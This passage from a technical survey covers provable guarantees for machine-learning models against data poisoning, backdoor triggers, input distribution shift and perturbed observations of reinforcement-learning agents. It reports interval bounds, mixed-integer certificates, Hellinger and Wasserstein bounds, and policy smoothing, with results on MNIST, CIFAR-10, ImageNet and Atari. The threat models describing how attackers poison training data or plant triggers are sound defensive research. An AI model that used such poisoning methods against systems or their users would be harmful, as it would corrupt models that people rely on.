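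For backdoors, the final calculation lets the test input vary along with the parameters, so the certificate covers the poisoned training data and the test-time trigger together, as the joint certificates from smoothing do.

All of these guarantees assume the same starting parameters and the same order of examples with and without the attack. An inserted example that pushed later examples into different batches would break that assumption.

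### Results from interval bounds

Sosnin and colleagues got useful bounds mainly with large batches and short training. Their largest data set had about two million records of household electricity use with 11 features each. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units for a single pass over this data, in batches of 10,000. The bound on the network's squared error remained informative even when the attacker could make limited changes to every record in a batch. Wider or deeper networks and higher learning rates loosened the bound.

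The MNIST experiment reduced each image to 32 features and used only three training steps, each on all 60,000 images. The certificates against label flips beat the label-noise method of Rosenfeld and colleagues when few labels were flipped, but they never beat partition aggregation with 3,000 networks.

They also fine-tuned a small network that had been trained to tell healthy from diseased eyes in retinal scans. The original training data left out one rare disease, so they fine-tuned the final layers on data that included scans of it. Each batch contained 6,000 scans, half of them potentially poisoned. With about 600 false labels per batch, the certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before fine-tuning. With more false labels than that, a defender who wanted only a guarantee would do better to skip the new data, provided the original training data were clean.

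Triggers were harder to certify against. Even with no poisoned training data, letting the attacker change each pixel of a test scan by 0.009 reduced certified accuracy to below 50%.

The largest network was a steering model for self-driving cars, with four convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned only the fully connected layers and allowed small errors in the steering labels. The bound on the squared error worsened as the number of poisoned labels grew, and the rate depended strongly on the size of the label errors.

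Computing the intervals takes much less computation than training thousands of models. A training step took about 1.3 times as long as usual for the steering model and nearly ten times as long for the retinal scans. The intervals are probably much wider than necessary, since simple attacks on the electricity model moved its parameters only slightly from the path they took on clean data, though stronger attacks might move them further.

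### Deleted records and private predictions

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) applies the same bounds to changes that involve no attacker. One is unlearning, where people ask a company to delete their data and remove its influence from a trained model. Retraining after every request takes a lot of computation. If a certificate shows that a prediction would stay the same after retraining, whichever n records were removed, the company could keep using the model for that prediction until it has received n requests. Deletion adds no unknown gradients, so it needs no clipping. Of the four kinds of change tested on a small synthetic data set, deletion had the tightest bounds.

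The other use of certificates is to reduce the noise needed for privacy. DP-SGD adds noise during training, but a defender can instead add noise to each prediction. For a yes-or-no classifier, the standard method adds enough noise to hide a change from 0 to 1, because one person's record might in principle flip the answer. If a certificate shows that a particular answer stays the same when any m training records are replaced, the defender can scale the noise to a change of e^(−βm) instead of 1, where β is one sixth of the privacy parameter ε. With ε = 2 and m = 15, this is about 0.007. The noise can't drop to zero, because the noise level itself would then reveal something about the data.

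With this method, Sosnin and colleagues kept accuracy close to that of noise-free predictions at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the standard method needed. They tested it on synthetic data, retinal scans and film reviews.

### Solving the whole training run exactly

*Abstract Gradient Training* also measures how much of the intervals' width an attacker could actually produce. Sosnin and colleagues compared intervals with mixed-integer programming, which combines yes-or-no variables, like those in Chen and colleagues' collective certificates, with continuous ones. The test used 128 training points in two dimensions, a classifier with ten parameters, 14 training batches and an attacker who can flip one label. The table shows the total width of the ten parameter intervals.

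| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic, one batch at a time | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Exact constraints, one batch at a time | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Linear approximation, all 14 batches together | 207.7 | 3 minutes |
| Exact constraints, all 14 batches together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Interval arithmetic made the total 22 times too wide. Solving each batch exactly but passing only an interval for each parameter to the next batch leaves most of the excess, because it discards the links between parameters and between steps. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) uses a similar step-by-step approach and is best suited to tabular data. Sosnin and colleagues retrained the classifier with every possible single flip and found that, for each limit from the exact calculation over all 14 batches, at least one flip reached it.

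*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) encodes the tampering, every training step and the test predictions in a single mixed-integer program. As the solver runs, it finds stronger attacks and proves tighter upper limits on the damage any attack can do. When the damage from the strongest attack found equals the limit, the worst case is known exactly. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate.

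The experiments used only linear models. The largest problem was to predict the progression of diabetes in 320 patients from ten features each. The solver found the most damaging way to alter 50 of the patients' outcome values by up to 0.5, and training on the altered values made the loss oscillate instead of settling. On 100 synthetic points, the solver could prove the worst case within an hour only for up to five flipped labels, and there are about 75 million ways to choose which five to flip.

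The interval methods certified 0% accuracy in all of these experiments. They do poorly on small data sets because each poisoned example makes up a larger share of a batch. Exact solving is therefore feasible only where interval bounds are weakest, and nobody has yet certified a medium-sized network tightly.

### Certificates for very wide networks

Another way to avoid following each training step is to study very wide networks, like those of Mohgaonkar and colleagues. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, its training depends on the data only through the labels and the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the network's outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in its weights. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) uses this kernel to certify networks that classify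 the nodes of a graph, such as people in a social network, against an attacker who alters the nodes' features.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, gave an exact certificate for flipped labels. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, an infinitely wide network trained with a standard loss predicts the sign of

y₁α₁Q₁ + … + yₘαₘQₘ,

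where yᵢ is the label of training example i, Qᵢ is the kernel value between that example and the test input, and αᵢ is a weight found by training. A label flip changes both yᵢ and the weights, so the attacker's problem contains a complete training problem. The training problem is convex, which makes it possible to replace it with a list of conditions that only its solutions satisfy. Because the labels take only two values, the products in these conditions can be rewritten as linear constraints without approximation. The result is a mixed-integer linear program that a standard solver can handle.

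The program grows with the number of labelled examples, so it suits graphs, where usually only a few nodes have labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues later avoided the program by using regularization strong enough to keep the weights fixed.

With an exact certificate, researchers can compare network designs, because a low score cannot come from a loose proof. On a small social graph of karate club members, Sabanayagam and colleagues found that flipping a single training label could cut one graph neural network's accuracy by 50%. A version without the nonlinear step between layers was much more robust. On all their data sets, most designs also had a medium range of attack sizes in which larger attacks did little further damage.

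The outputs of a network of finite width w differ from those of the ideal model by an amount that shrinks roughly as (ln w)/√w, with probability approaching 1 as w grows. A certificate for a real network is therefore reliable only if the network is wide enough.

### Training as a random process

Interval bounds and exact programs cover one training run with a fixed random seed. *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri and Zamani, 2026) uses barrier certificates, a tool from control theory, to account for the randomness of training. A barrier is a function of the model's parameters that is small where training starts and large wherever the model would be unacceptable. In a simple version, the barrier is never negative and its expected value never rises during a training step, whatever the attacker does within the limit. If it starts at 1 and is at least 100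 in the unacceptable region, the chance that training ever enters that region is at most 1%.

Taheri and Zamani represent the barrier with a neural network and check its conditions on a sample of cases. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, because training may still end badly with a small probability and the sample may have missed a case that violates the conditions. The method looks for the largest change to the training data that it can certify at a chosen confidence level. They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers.

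### Compared with noise and voting

The methods differ in what they ask of the defender and in what they prove.

| Method | Change to the model | Deterministic proof | Attacks covered | Largest use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or random subsamples | Many models vote | Rarely, because the defender samples the votes | Depends on the noise; can include triggers | CIFAR-10 with 10,000 models |
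| Partition aggregation | Many models vote | Yes | Any change to a limited number of examples | Fine-tuning a language model with a billion parameters |
| Interval bounds | Clipped gradients if the attacker can replace examples | Yes, for a fixed seed | Limited changes, replacements and triggers | Fine-tuning the last layers of small image networks |
| Exact programs | None | Yes, for a fixed seed | Limited changes, replacements and triggers | Linear models with 320 examples |
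| Tangent kernel | Very wide layers | Yes, at infinite width | Label flips; altered features and backdoors in graphs | CIFAR-10, with strong regularization |
| Barrier certificates | None | No | Changes of limited size | CIFAR-10 |

Voting currently gives much stronger guarantees for large models. Direct bounds are more useful when a defender has the compute for only one model or needs to analyse a training procedure already in use. On MNIST, the interval certificates took seconds to compute, compared with about 20 hours to train the 3,000 networks for partition aggregation.

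Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining direct bounds with partition aggregation. A bound on each model's training might prove that some poisoning cannot change its vote, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues showed for label flips. But each model would train on a small data set, where interval bounds are weakest.

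## Guaranteed accuracy when the input distribution shifts

The useful certificate for distribution shift is a lower bound on accuracy that holds for every new distribution within a stated distance of the old one. Randomized smoothing already does this at the scale of a single image. An attack shifts the distribution of the image's noisy copies, and Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the certificate as a bound on an average under that shift.

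Two proposals from 2022 extend the idea to a whole population of inputs, but they measure a shift differently. Kumar and colleagues measure how far the inputs move, and add noise to each input so that small movements have little effect. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, measure how much the old and new distributions overlap, and leave the model unchanged. (Weber was also the first author of RAB.)

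### Adding noise to every input

If each example from the original distribution is matched with one from the shifted distribution, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance between partners that any matching can achieve. Kumar and colleagues set the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, so the shift can change an input but not its label.

The defence classifies one noisy copy of each input instead of taking a vote over many, so a prediction takes a single run of the model. The model's accuracy is the probability that it correctly classifies a random noisy copy of a random input.

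The proof uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives an equivalent definition in terms of matching: total variation is the smallest possible chance that two matched draws differ. For two Gaussian clouds with standard deviation σ and centres a distance d apart, it equals

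ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1.

Kumar and colleagues proved that if the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at most ε, the noisy model's accuracy on them differs by at most ψ(ε). The proof matches inputs from one distribution with inputs from the other so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible, which makes it at most ε. For a pair at distance d, the total variation between the noisy versions of the two inputs is at most ψ(d). The average of any quantity between 0 and 1 changes by at most the total variation, so the chance of a correct answer differs by at most ψ(d). The difference in overall accuracy is therefore at most the average of ψ(d) over all pairs. Since ψ is concave (its curve flattens as d grows), this average is at most ψ at the average distance, which is at most ψ(ε).

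For example, suppose the noisy model has an accuracy of 0.85 on the original distribution, with σ = 0.5. If the inputs move by 0.2 on average, accuracy falls by at most 2Φ(0.2) − 1, or about 0.16, so it stays above 0.69. Moving a tenth of the inputs by 2 and leaving the rest alone gives the same average distance, but lowers accuracy by at most about 0.10.

This bound can't be improved much unless the defender knows more about the model. Suppose the model always classifies half the images correctly and classifies each of the others correctly 70% of the time, so its average accuracy is again 85%. An attacker can choose to move only the second half, each by 0.4. By the worst-case calculation for a single image, accuracy on those images can fall to 39%, which brings overall accuracy down to about 70%.

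The theorem covers any score between 0 and 1, such as the overlap between an object's predicted region and its actual region. Kumar and colleagues certified accuracy over a whole distribution in about 25 seconds, at 99.9% confidence. They used 100,000 noisy samples, the same number Cohen and colleagues used to certify one image.

### Shifts in colour, hue and brightness

A change of lighting can alter every pixel, so its size in pixel values is far too large for the Gaussian bound. Kumar and colleagues therefore measure some shifts by the settings of the transformation that produced them. A colour shift has three settings, one each for red, green and blue. Each channel is multiplied by 2 raised to the power of its setting, and the image is then rescaled to make its brightest value 1. For example, the settings (1, −1, 0) double red and halve green before the rescaling. The size of this shift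 is the Euclidean length of the settings vector, about 1.41, however many pixels the image has.

The noise is then a random colour shift. The proof carries over only if applying one shift after another is equivalent to applying a single shift with the sum of their settings. Adding noise to a shifted image is then the same as adding noise with a displaced centre to the original image, so the proof again compares two overlapping clouds, this time in three dimensions. Kumar and colleagues proved this additive property for shifts in colour, in hue, and in brightness and saturation together, but the last proof covers only increases.

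They tested all three on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network, trained on images randomly shifted in the same way. In one comparison for colour, where the noise had a standard deviation of 10, an average shift as large as doubling red and halving green can lower accuracy by at most 5.6 percentage points. Noise this strong often makes one channel hundreds of times brighter than the others, so the classifier usually receives an image in shades of a single colour.

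Kumar and colleagues also tested an extreme version of this, which picks one of the three colour channels at random, rescales it and sets the other two to zero. A colour shift changes only the relative strength of the channels, so the result has the same distribution before and after the shift, and certified accuracy stayed at 87.1% for colour shifts of every size. Similarly, hues lie on a circle, and rotating them by a random angle drawn from the full circle hides any earlier rotation. Certified accuracy under hue shifts was 87.9%.

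In both cases the classifier loses some information from every image, shifted or not. Hong and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network scored 92%, which suggests that the loss lowers accuracy by about five points, though the networks differ.

For brightness and saturation, the noise was uniform between 0 and a limit a, and an average shift of ε lowers accuracy by at most ε/a. With a = 12, the setting used in the comparison with undefended models, an average shift of 1 lowers accuracy by at most 8.3 percentage points. A brightness setting of 1 adds the image's average brightness to every pixel before rescaling.

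For all three transformations, the certified accuracy was often higher than an undefended model's measured accuracy under random shifts of the same average size. An attacker who chose the worst shifts could have lowered the undefended model's accuracy further.

### An attacker with an average budget

The same theorem applies to an attacker who perturbs pixels and only has to keep the average size of the changes within a limit. This attacker can skip images that the model already misclassifies or that would need a large change, and use their share of the limit on images that are easier to get misclassified. Suppose that the smallest changes that cause five images to be misclassified have lengths 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 1 and 3. With a limit of 0.2 per image, the attacker can get two of them misclassified. An average limit of 0.2 allows a total change of 1 across the five images, which is enough for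 three.

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) measured, on larger networks, how much an attacker gains when the limit applies to the average change across images instead of to each image. It built on a 2023 result by Ho-Nguyen and Wright, who showed that the strongest attack concentrates its changes on the inputs closest to being misclassified. One CIFAR-10 network, trained to resist attacks, scored 84.6% on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 55.5% when the attacker could change every pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, and to 12.9% when the largest pixel change in each image could average 8 levels across the images. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 levels, the corresponding figures for another network were 52.9%, 25.3% and zero.

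These attacks show how far accuracy can fall but do not guarantee a minimum, because the exact distance from an image to the nearest one a neural network misclassifies is hard to compute. Adding noise makes these distances unnecessary. In a CIFAR-10 test, Kumar and colleagues attacked an undefended network, starting with the most fragile images. Its accuracy fell far below what they could certify for the noisy model at the same average perturbation size.

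### Data sets designed to be unlearnable

An "unlearnable" data set contains small changes to every example, meant to make the data useless for training. A model trained on it does well on other examples from the same altered source but poorly on ordinary ones. People could use this to stop companies from training models on their photographs. A dishonest seller could also use it to sell data that passes a buyer's checks but produces a worthless classifier.

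Kumar and colleagues treat the altered examples as a shift of the clean distribution. If each change has length at most ε, the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at most ε, so a noisy model's accuracy on clean data is at least its accuracy on altered validation data minus ψ(ε). The theorem holds for any fixed model, including one trained entirely on altered data. With σ = 0.4, the gap is at most 20 points when the changes have length 0.2. At length 1 the limit is 79 points, so the guarantee is very weak.

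The experiment required a weaker attack than the original, in which the attacker designs all the changes together. That makes the examples depend on one another, so the validation score is not a reliable estimate. Kumar and colleagues instead had the attacker train a model on 20,000 separate images and use it to alter each released image independently. This still fooled undefended networks, which scored well on altered validation images and badly on clean test images. The noisy model had similar scores on both even when the changes were large, but its accuracy was much lower overall. The theorem limits only the difference between the two scores, so an attacker could still make the data useless to a buyer by lowering both.

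### Bounding the error of an unchanged model

Weber and colleagues make no change to the model and need no access to its internals. They measure a shift by the Hellinger distance, H, between the original and new distributions of inputs and labels. If p and q are the two densities, then

H² = 1 − ∫√(pq).

H is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For a model with error rate e on the original distribution, Weber and colleagues proved that the error rate on any distribution within distance H is at most

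e + 2H(1 − H²)√(2 − H²) · √(e(1 − e)) + H²(2 − H²)(1 − 2e).

With e = 0.2 and H = 0.1, the three terms are 0.2, 0.112 and 0.012, so the error can rise from 20% to at most 32.4%.

The proof treats the square root of each density as a vector of length 1. The integral above is then the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and H = 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 8.1 degrees. The error rate is the squared sine of the angle between a distribution's vector and the closest vector of a distribution on which the model is never wrong, so an error of 20% corresponds to 26.6 degrees. The worst shift adds 8.1 degrees to this angle, which gives 34.7 degrees and an error of 32.4%. The bound reaches 100% when the total angle is 90 degrees, which for this model happens at H = 0.74.

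A real shift can reach this bound without introducing any new inputs. If the inputs that the model misclassifies go from 20% to 32.4% of the data, the Hellinger distance between the original and shifted distributions is 0.1.

Weber and colleagues also calculated the distance for a population that includes an entirely new kind of data. For each distance, the table gives the corresponding share of new data and the highest error the formula allows.

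| Hellinger distance | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wholly new data | 0.5% | 2% | 8% | 17% | 44% |
| Highest error, starting from 5% | 8.5% | 12.9% | 23.8% | 36.9% | 66.0% |
| Highest error, starting from 20% | 25.9% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 60.5% | 85.9% |

The bounds are loose for this kind of shift. If 2% of the data is new and the model gets all of it wrong, its error rises from 20% to only 21.6%. The formula gives an upper bound of 32.4% because it must hold for every shift at the same distance.

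### Results on ImageNet and text

The method works for any loss with a known maximum, and the general formula needs only the mean and variance of the loss on the original distribution, so developers can apply it to very large models. Weber and colleagues obtained the first informative certificates of this kind on ImageNet, for a large image classifier called EfficientNet-B7. They did the same for two language models, BERT on Yelp reviews and DeBERTa on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

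These certificates hold with 99% probability and include an allowance for estimating the error from a sample. The allowance for the error rate alone is 3.6 points with the 2,000 reviews in the Yelp test set and 1.6 points with the 10,000 sentence pairs from SNLI.

Weber and colleagues tested how loose the bound is by generating 100,000 random changes in class frequencies for CIFAR-10 and Yelp. The bound held every time, with a clear gap between it and the measured results. Some of the gap arises because random changes are rarely the worst ones, but much of it comes from the bound itself. For example, if one of ten equally common classes disappears, the Hellinger distance is 0.23, and the upper bound for a model with 5% error is 27%. The true error cannot exceed 5.6%, because the remaining inputs are unchanged and each is only a ninth more common.

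In another test, the bound was nearly exact. The training images showed the digits 0 to 4 in green and 5 to 9 in red, and the test images had the colours reversed. A classifier that relied on colour was right on the training images and wrong on the reversed ones. For a model with no errors on the original data, the formula's bound on the error for a mixture of the two equals the share of reversed images.

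### Inputs that move and inputs that become more common

Kumar and colleagues object to distances based on overlap because they reach their maximum whenever two distributions don't overlap. Suppose a new camera makes every photograph slightly darker, and none of the darker photographs could have come from the old camera. The Hellinger distance is then 1, however slight the darkening, and the bound allows an error of 100%. The Wasserstein distance, by contrast, is small if the change is small.

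When class frequencies shift, the old and new distributions still overlap almost completely, so they go too far in treating all distribution shifts as having no overlap. If cats increase from 10% to 11% of the images, any matching between the two distributions must pair some images that have different labels. The Wasserstein distance they use is then infinite and gives no useful guarantee. The Hellinger distance is only about 0.01, which means an error of 20% can rise to at most 21.3%.

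The two guarantees cover different kinds of change, but many real shifts combine both. In winter, for example, images are darker and show fewer cyclists. A defender could chain the two bounds by applying the Hellinger formula to the noisy model and then subtracting ψ(ε). For the model with 85% accuracy and σ = 0.5, this guarantees at least 58% accuracy after a change in frequencies at Hellinger distance 0.1 followed by an average movement of 0.2.

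Total variation also measures overlap, so the proof by Kumar and colleagues would fail for the same reason if they applied total variation directly to the images. The proof works because they apply it to the noisy copies.

### Wasserstein bounds without noise

Researchers studied distribution shift with Wasserstein distances before anyone combined them with smoothing. In Wasserstein robust optimization, a developer trains a model to minimize its loss on the worst distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance ε of the training data. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit that an input moves, it is easy to prove that the average loss rises by at most Lε on any distribution within that distance.

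A useful L is hard to find. Accuracy has no finite L because it jumps from 1 to 0 at a decision boundary. Smooth losses have one, but it is very hard to compute exactly for a neural network, and the usual estimate multiplies a factor for each layer, so it grows quickly with depth. Averaging accuracy over random noise solves this problem by limiting how fast it can change. With σ = 0.5, the average accuracy of any network changes by at most 0.8 per unit of distance.

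Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, took a different approach, which Weber and colleagues restate. The attacker has a budget B for the average squared distance and, in the calculation, pays a price λ for each unit of it. The worst average loss equals the smallest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of

λB + average over examples x of max over x′ of (loss at x′ − λ‖x′ − x‖²).

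The calculation is tractable only if the maximization has a single peak. This is guaranteed when λ is larger than a smoothness constant, which limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For deep networks this constant can be huge, and a λ above it makes the first term so large that the bound is useless. If the constant were 1,000 and B were 0.01, that term alone would add more than 10 to a loss that might never exceed 1.

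Weber and colleagues compared the certificate from Sinha and colleagues with their own Hellinger bound on two-dimensional data, using small networks and shifts for which both distances have exact formulas. Sinha's certificate soon became uninformative as the shift grew, and it loosened as the networks got wider or deeper. So did a bound based on L. The Hellinger bound depends only on the mean and variance of the loss, so network size hardly affected it.

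More recently, *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaced the constant L with a curve. For each distance t, it finds the most the loss can rise when any training example moves that far, then takes the lowest concave curve above these values. Like the proof by Kumar and colleagues, its proof matches examples and uses concavity, but it needs neither noise nor smoothness. In regression tests, the curve gave tighter bounds than L. The improvement does not extend to the accuracy of an ordinary classifier, because the curve depends on the most fragile example. If one correctly classified image lies at distance 0.001 from the boundary, the curve reaches 1 at t = 0.001.

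Bounds on a smooth loss also do not determine which model is more accurate. Le and colleagues proved that a model with no errors anywhere in the Wasserstein ball can have a higher worst-case loss than one that is almost always wrong. For example, with ten classes and cross-entropy loss, a model that gives the right class just over a tenth of the probability and splits the rest equally among the other nine is correct but has a loss of about 2.3. A model that splits almost all the probability between the right class and a slightly more likely wrong one makes an error but has a loss of only about 0.7.

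### The size of the real shift

All of these guarantees assume a limit on the size of the shift, but developers seldom know how large it will be. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) notes that controlling the risk of a model trained in a simulator and used in the real world requires outside information about the mismatch between the two. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) assumes that no example moves further than a radius η, then adds η to the threshold that keeps a prediction's stated margin of error valid.

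Other recent work extends Wasserstein guarantees to new quantities and also takes the radius as given. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studies language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, and requires them to do well on every distribution of tasks within a chosen distance. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) bounds how much a measure of fairness between two groups can change when each input moves by at most δ. The bound is the share of inputs within δ of the decision boundary, divided by the share of inputs in the smaller group. If 2% of inputs are that close to the boundary and 20% belong to the smaller group, the measure can change by at most 10 percentage points.

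The distance between two distributions is hard to estimate from data. When only the class frequencies change, the old and new frequencies are enough to calculate it, but Weber and colleagues call the general problem of estimating the Hellinger distance from samples largely open. They could not measure distances from the test sample itself, because any continuous distribution is at Hellinger distance 1 from a finite set of points. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers approximated energy data with a mixture of Gaussians so they could compute a Hellinger distance. The Hellinger bound they tested gave no guarantee for shifts above a certain size.

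The distance that Kumar and colleagues use is infinite if no setting of their transformation turns the old image into the new one. At dusk, shadows lengthen and street lamps come on, so the red values in a scene do not all change by the same factor. The constant 87.1% therefore applies to exact colour shifts of any size, but not to the change from day to evening in a real scene. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that fixed distances like theirs may not suit more complicated changes such as weather.

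Developers can also wait for unlabelled examples from the new distribution and use them to bound a particular classifier's error. Rosenfeld and Garg's 2023 method, Dis², does this without requiring them to choose a distance in advance, and *ODD* (2025) builds on it. These bounds depend on assumptions that can fail, and *ODD* reports how often the observed error exceeds the bound. The bounds are also available only after the shift has begun, whereas a certificate for a whole Wasserstein or Hellinger ball can be issued before deployment.

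### When the right answer changes

Kumar and colleagues assume that an input keeps its label when the shift changes it. This is reasonable for a photo of a dog in unusual light. For a classifier of tomato ripeness, however, changing red to green changes the correct label, and under a certificate for hue shifts, "ripe" would still count as correct for a tomato that is now green.

Weber and colleagues define the Hellinger ball over inputs and labels together, so it includes distributions in which the correct labels have changed. With unlabelled data, however, developers can compare only the inputs, and this gives the right distance only if the rule that assigns labels has stayed the same. Suppose a company changes its definition of spam and reverses the correct answer for 10% of emails. The emails themselves are the same as before, so the measured distance is zero, but the filter's error can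 rise by 10 percentage points. Detecting the change requires labelled examples from the new distribution, and with enough of those the company could measure the filter's accuracy directly.

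## Guaranteed reward when an agent's observations are perturbed

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so an attacker who perturbs one observation can change the rest of the episode. In the usual threat model, the attacker does not alter the environment, and the agent trained on clean experience. The goal is a lower bound on the agent's expected return.

The simplest approach adds Gaussian noise to every observation and treats all the observations in an episode as one long input, as RAB does with a training set. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues would then apply if the attack changed only the mean of the noise.

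### Why the standard proof fails

Kumar, Levine and Feizi, in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a two-step episode to show that an attacker can adapt its perturbations to the agent's actions. The agent adds noise to the first observation and acts on the result. Its action may reveal something about the noise, which the attacker can use to choose the second perturbation.

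Suppose the attacker leaves the first observation alone and perturbs the second only if the first noise value was positive. Only half of the distribution of noisy observations then shifts, so the result is no longer a Gaussian with a new centre, and the standard proof does not cover it. In a video game, an attacker could similarly wait until the noise caused a bad move and attack only then.

### Policy smoothing

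In policy smoothing, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation and acts on the noisy version. It uses one noisy copy per step instead of a vote over many, so it needs no more computation than an ordinary agent. If the attacker adds perturbations ε₁, …, ε_T over an episode of T steps, the threat model limits their combined length:

√(‖ε₁‖² + … + ‖ε_T‖²) ≤ B.

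The attacker can split this budget across the steps in any way, and can choose each perturbation after seeing every earlier state, action and noisy observation.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi proved that if the agent reaches a given return with probability p when nobody attacks, it still reaches that return under any such attack with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

This formula is the same as the one for a single image, except that the episode's budget replaces the length of one perturbation, so an attacker gains nothing by adapting in the worst case.

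The proof first shows that it only has to cover deterministic attackers, whose every perturbation is a fixed function of what has happened so far. An attacker who makes random choices is picking at random from a set of deterministic strategies, and at least one of these does as much damage as the average.

The next step, an adaptive version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, works backwards from the end of the episode. For any given history, the remaining noise is a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, so the worst-case damage depends only on the combined length of the remaining perturbations, not on their directions or how the attacker divides them among steps. If the last two perturbations have lengths 3 and 4, a single perturbation of length 5 at the earlier of the two steps is just as harmful. Repeating this replacement leaves one perturbation of length B, in the first coordinate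 of the first observation. The proof then compares two Gaussians whose centres are B apart, as in the proof for images.

The worst case is a game with a single step. The agent wins if the first coordinate of its noisy observation is below a cutoff. For the agent to win with probability p, the cutoff must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) above the coordinate's true value. An attacker who raises the observed value by B shrinks this distance to σΦ⁻¹(p) − B, so the agent wins with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ). This equals the bound, so improving the bound requires assumptions about the environment or the policy. In an ordinary game, using the whole budget B on the first observation may be a poor attack.

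For example, suppose an agent reaches a certain score in 95% of episodes. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, so when B equals σ, the agent still reaches that score in at least Φ(1.645 − 1), or 74%, of episodes. When B is 2σ, the guarantee falls to 36%.

### From one score to the expected return

The theorem applies to any target score, so combining its guarantees across scores gives a lower bound on the expected return. In Cartpole, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, and the return is the number of steps before the pole falls, up to 200. Suppose the pole stays up for at least 100 steps in 99% of episodes and for all 200 in 90%. The expected return is then at least 100 × 0.99 + 100 × 0.90 = 189. With B = σ, the two percentages are still at least 91% and 61%, so the expected return is at least 152.

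The defender estimates these shares by playing many episodes with noise but no attack. Kumar, Levine and Feizi used 10,000 episodes for each certificate and a confidence level of 95%. The guarantee covers the average reward over episodes, so any particular episode may still go badly.

### The effect of long episodes

Many threat models limit each perturbation instead of the total. If the attacker can change each observation by a length of up to b, the total over T steps can reach b√T. The table shows how much of a 95% chance of success remains when b is a tenth of σ.

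| Steps | 1 | 10 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 0.1σ | 0.32σ | σ | 2σ | 3.2σ |
| Guaranteed chance of success | 94% | 91% | 74% | 36% | 6% |

More noise would offset the larger budget, but an episode four times as long would need twice as much noise, and the amount the agent can tolerate does not grow with episode length.

In the video game Pong, Kumar, Levine and Feizi obtained useful certificates for a single round, which ends when either side scores. In a full game, played until one side has 21 points, the guaranteed return was no higher than the return an undefended agent earned under attack. The theorem assumes nothing about the game, so its bound must hold even in an environment where one early perturbation ruins everything that follows. In Pong, each round depends only loosely on the one before, so an attacker has to use part of the budget on every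 round, but the certificate cannot reflect this.

### Results in four environments

The experiments covered two control problems and two Atari games.

| Environment | What the agent observes | Length of an episode | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Four measurements of position and motion | Up to 200 steps | Steps before the pole falls |
| Pong, one round | Greyscale images of 84 × 84 pixels | About 100 steps | 1 for a win, 0 for a loss |
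| Freeway | Greyscale images of 84 × 84 pixels | 250 steps | Game score |
| Mountain Car | Position and velocity | Up to 999 steps | 1 for reaching the goal, 0 otherwise |

On Cartpole and one-round Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed return was higher than the return an undefended agent earned under attack. Kumar, Levine and Feizi do not report this for Freeway or Mountain Car. Their attack used its budget only on steps where, by the agent's own estimates, a wrong action would greatly reduce its return.

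Two choices in the experiments affect what the guarantees mean. Most of the agents act on the last four or five observations, and the attacker could alter each one only when it first arrived. This fits an attacker who has access to a sensor but not to the agent's memory. The Atari games also sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. Otherwise, an agent could memorize a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen, and the test would be meaningless because no change to the observations could affect it.

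Smoothed agents earned much more reward under attack than their certificates guaranteed. This may be because real games are less harsh than the worst case, or because the attack was weak. A smoothed agent is hard to attack because it acts on one random draw of noise that the attacker cannot predict. A perturbation that would change the action on most draws may fail on the one the agent uses.

### Certifying one action at a time

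Earlier work certified each step separately, mostly for agents with a Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future return from each available action. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes one such method, CARRL, developed by Lütjens, Everett and How. For each action, CARRL computes how low the estimate could be for any observation near the one received, then takes the action for which this lowest value is highest. But the network's estimates may be wrong, so this does not guarantee the return the agent will actually collect.

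Zhang and colleagues instead certified in 2020 that the agent's action stays the same. If this holds at every step, the attack has no effect on the episode, but if it fails at even one step, there is no useful guarantee on the return.

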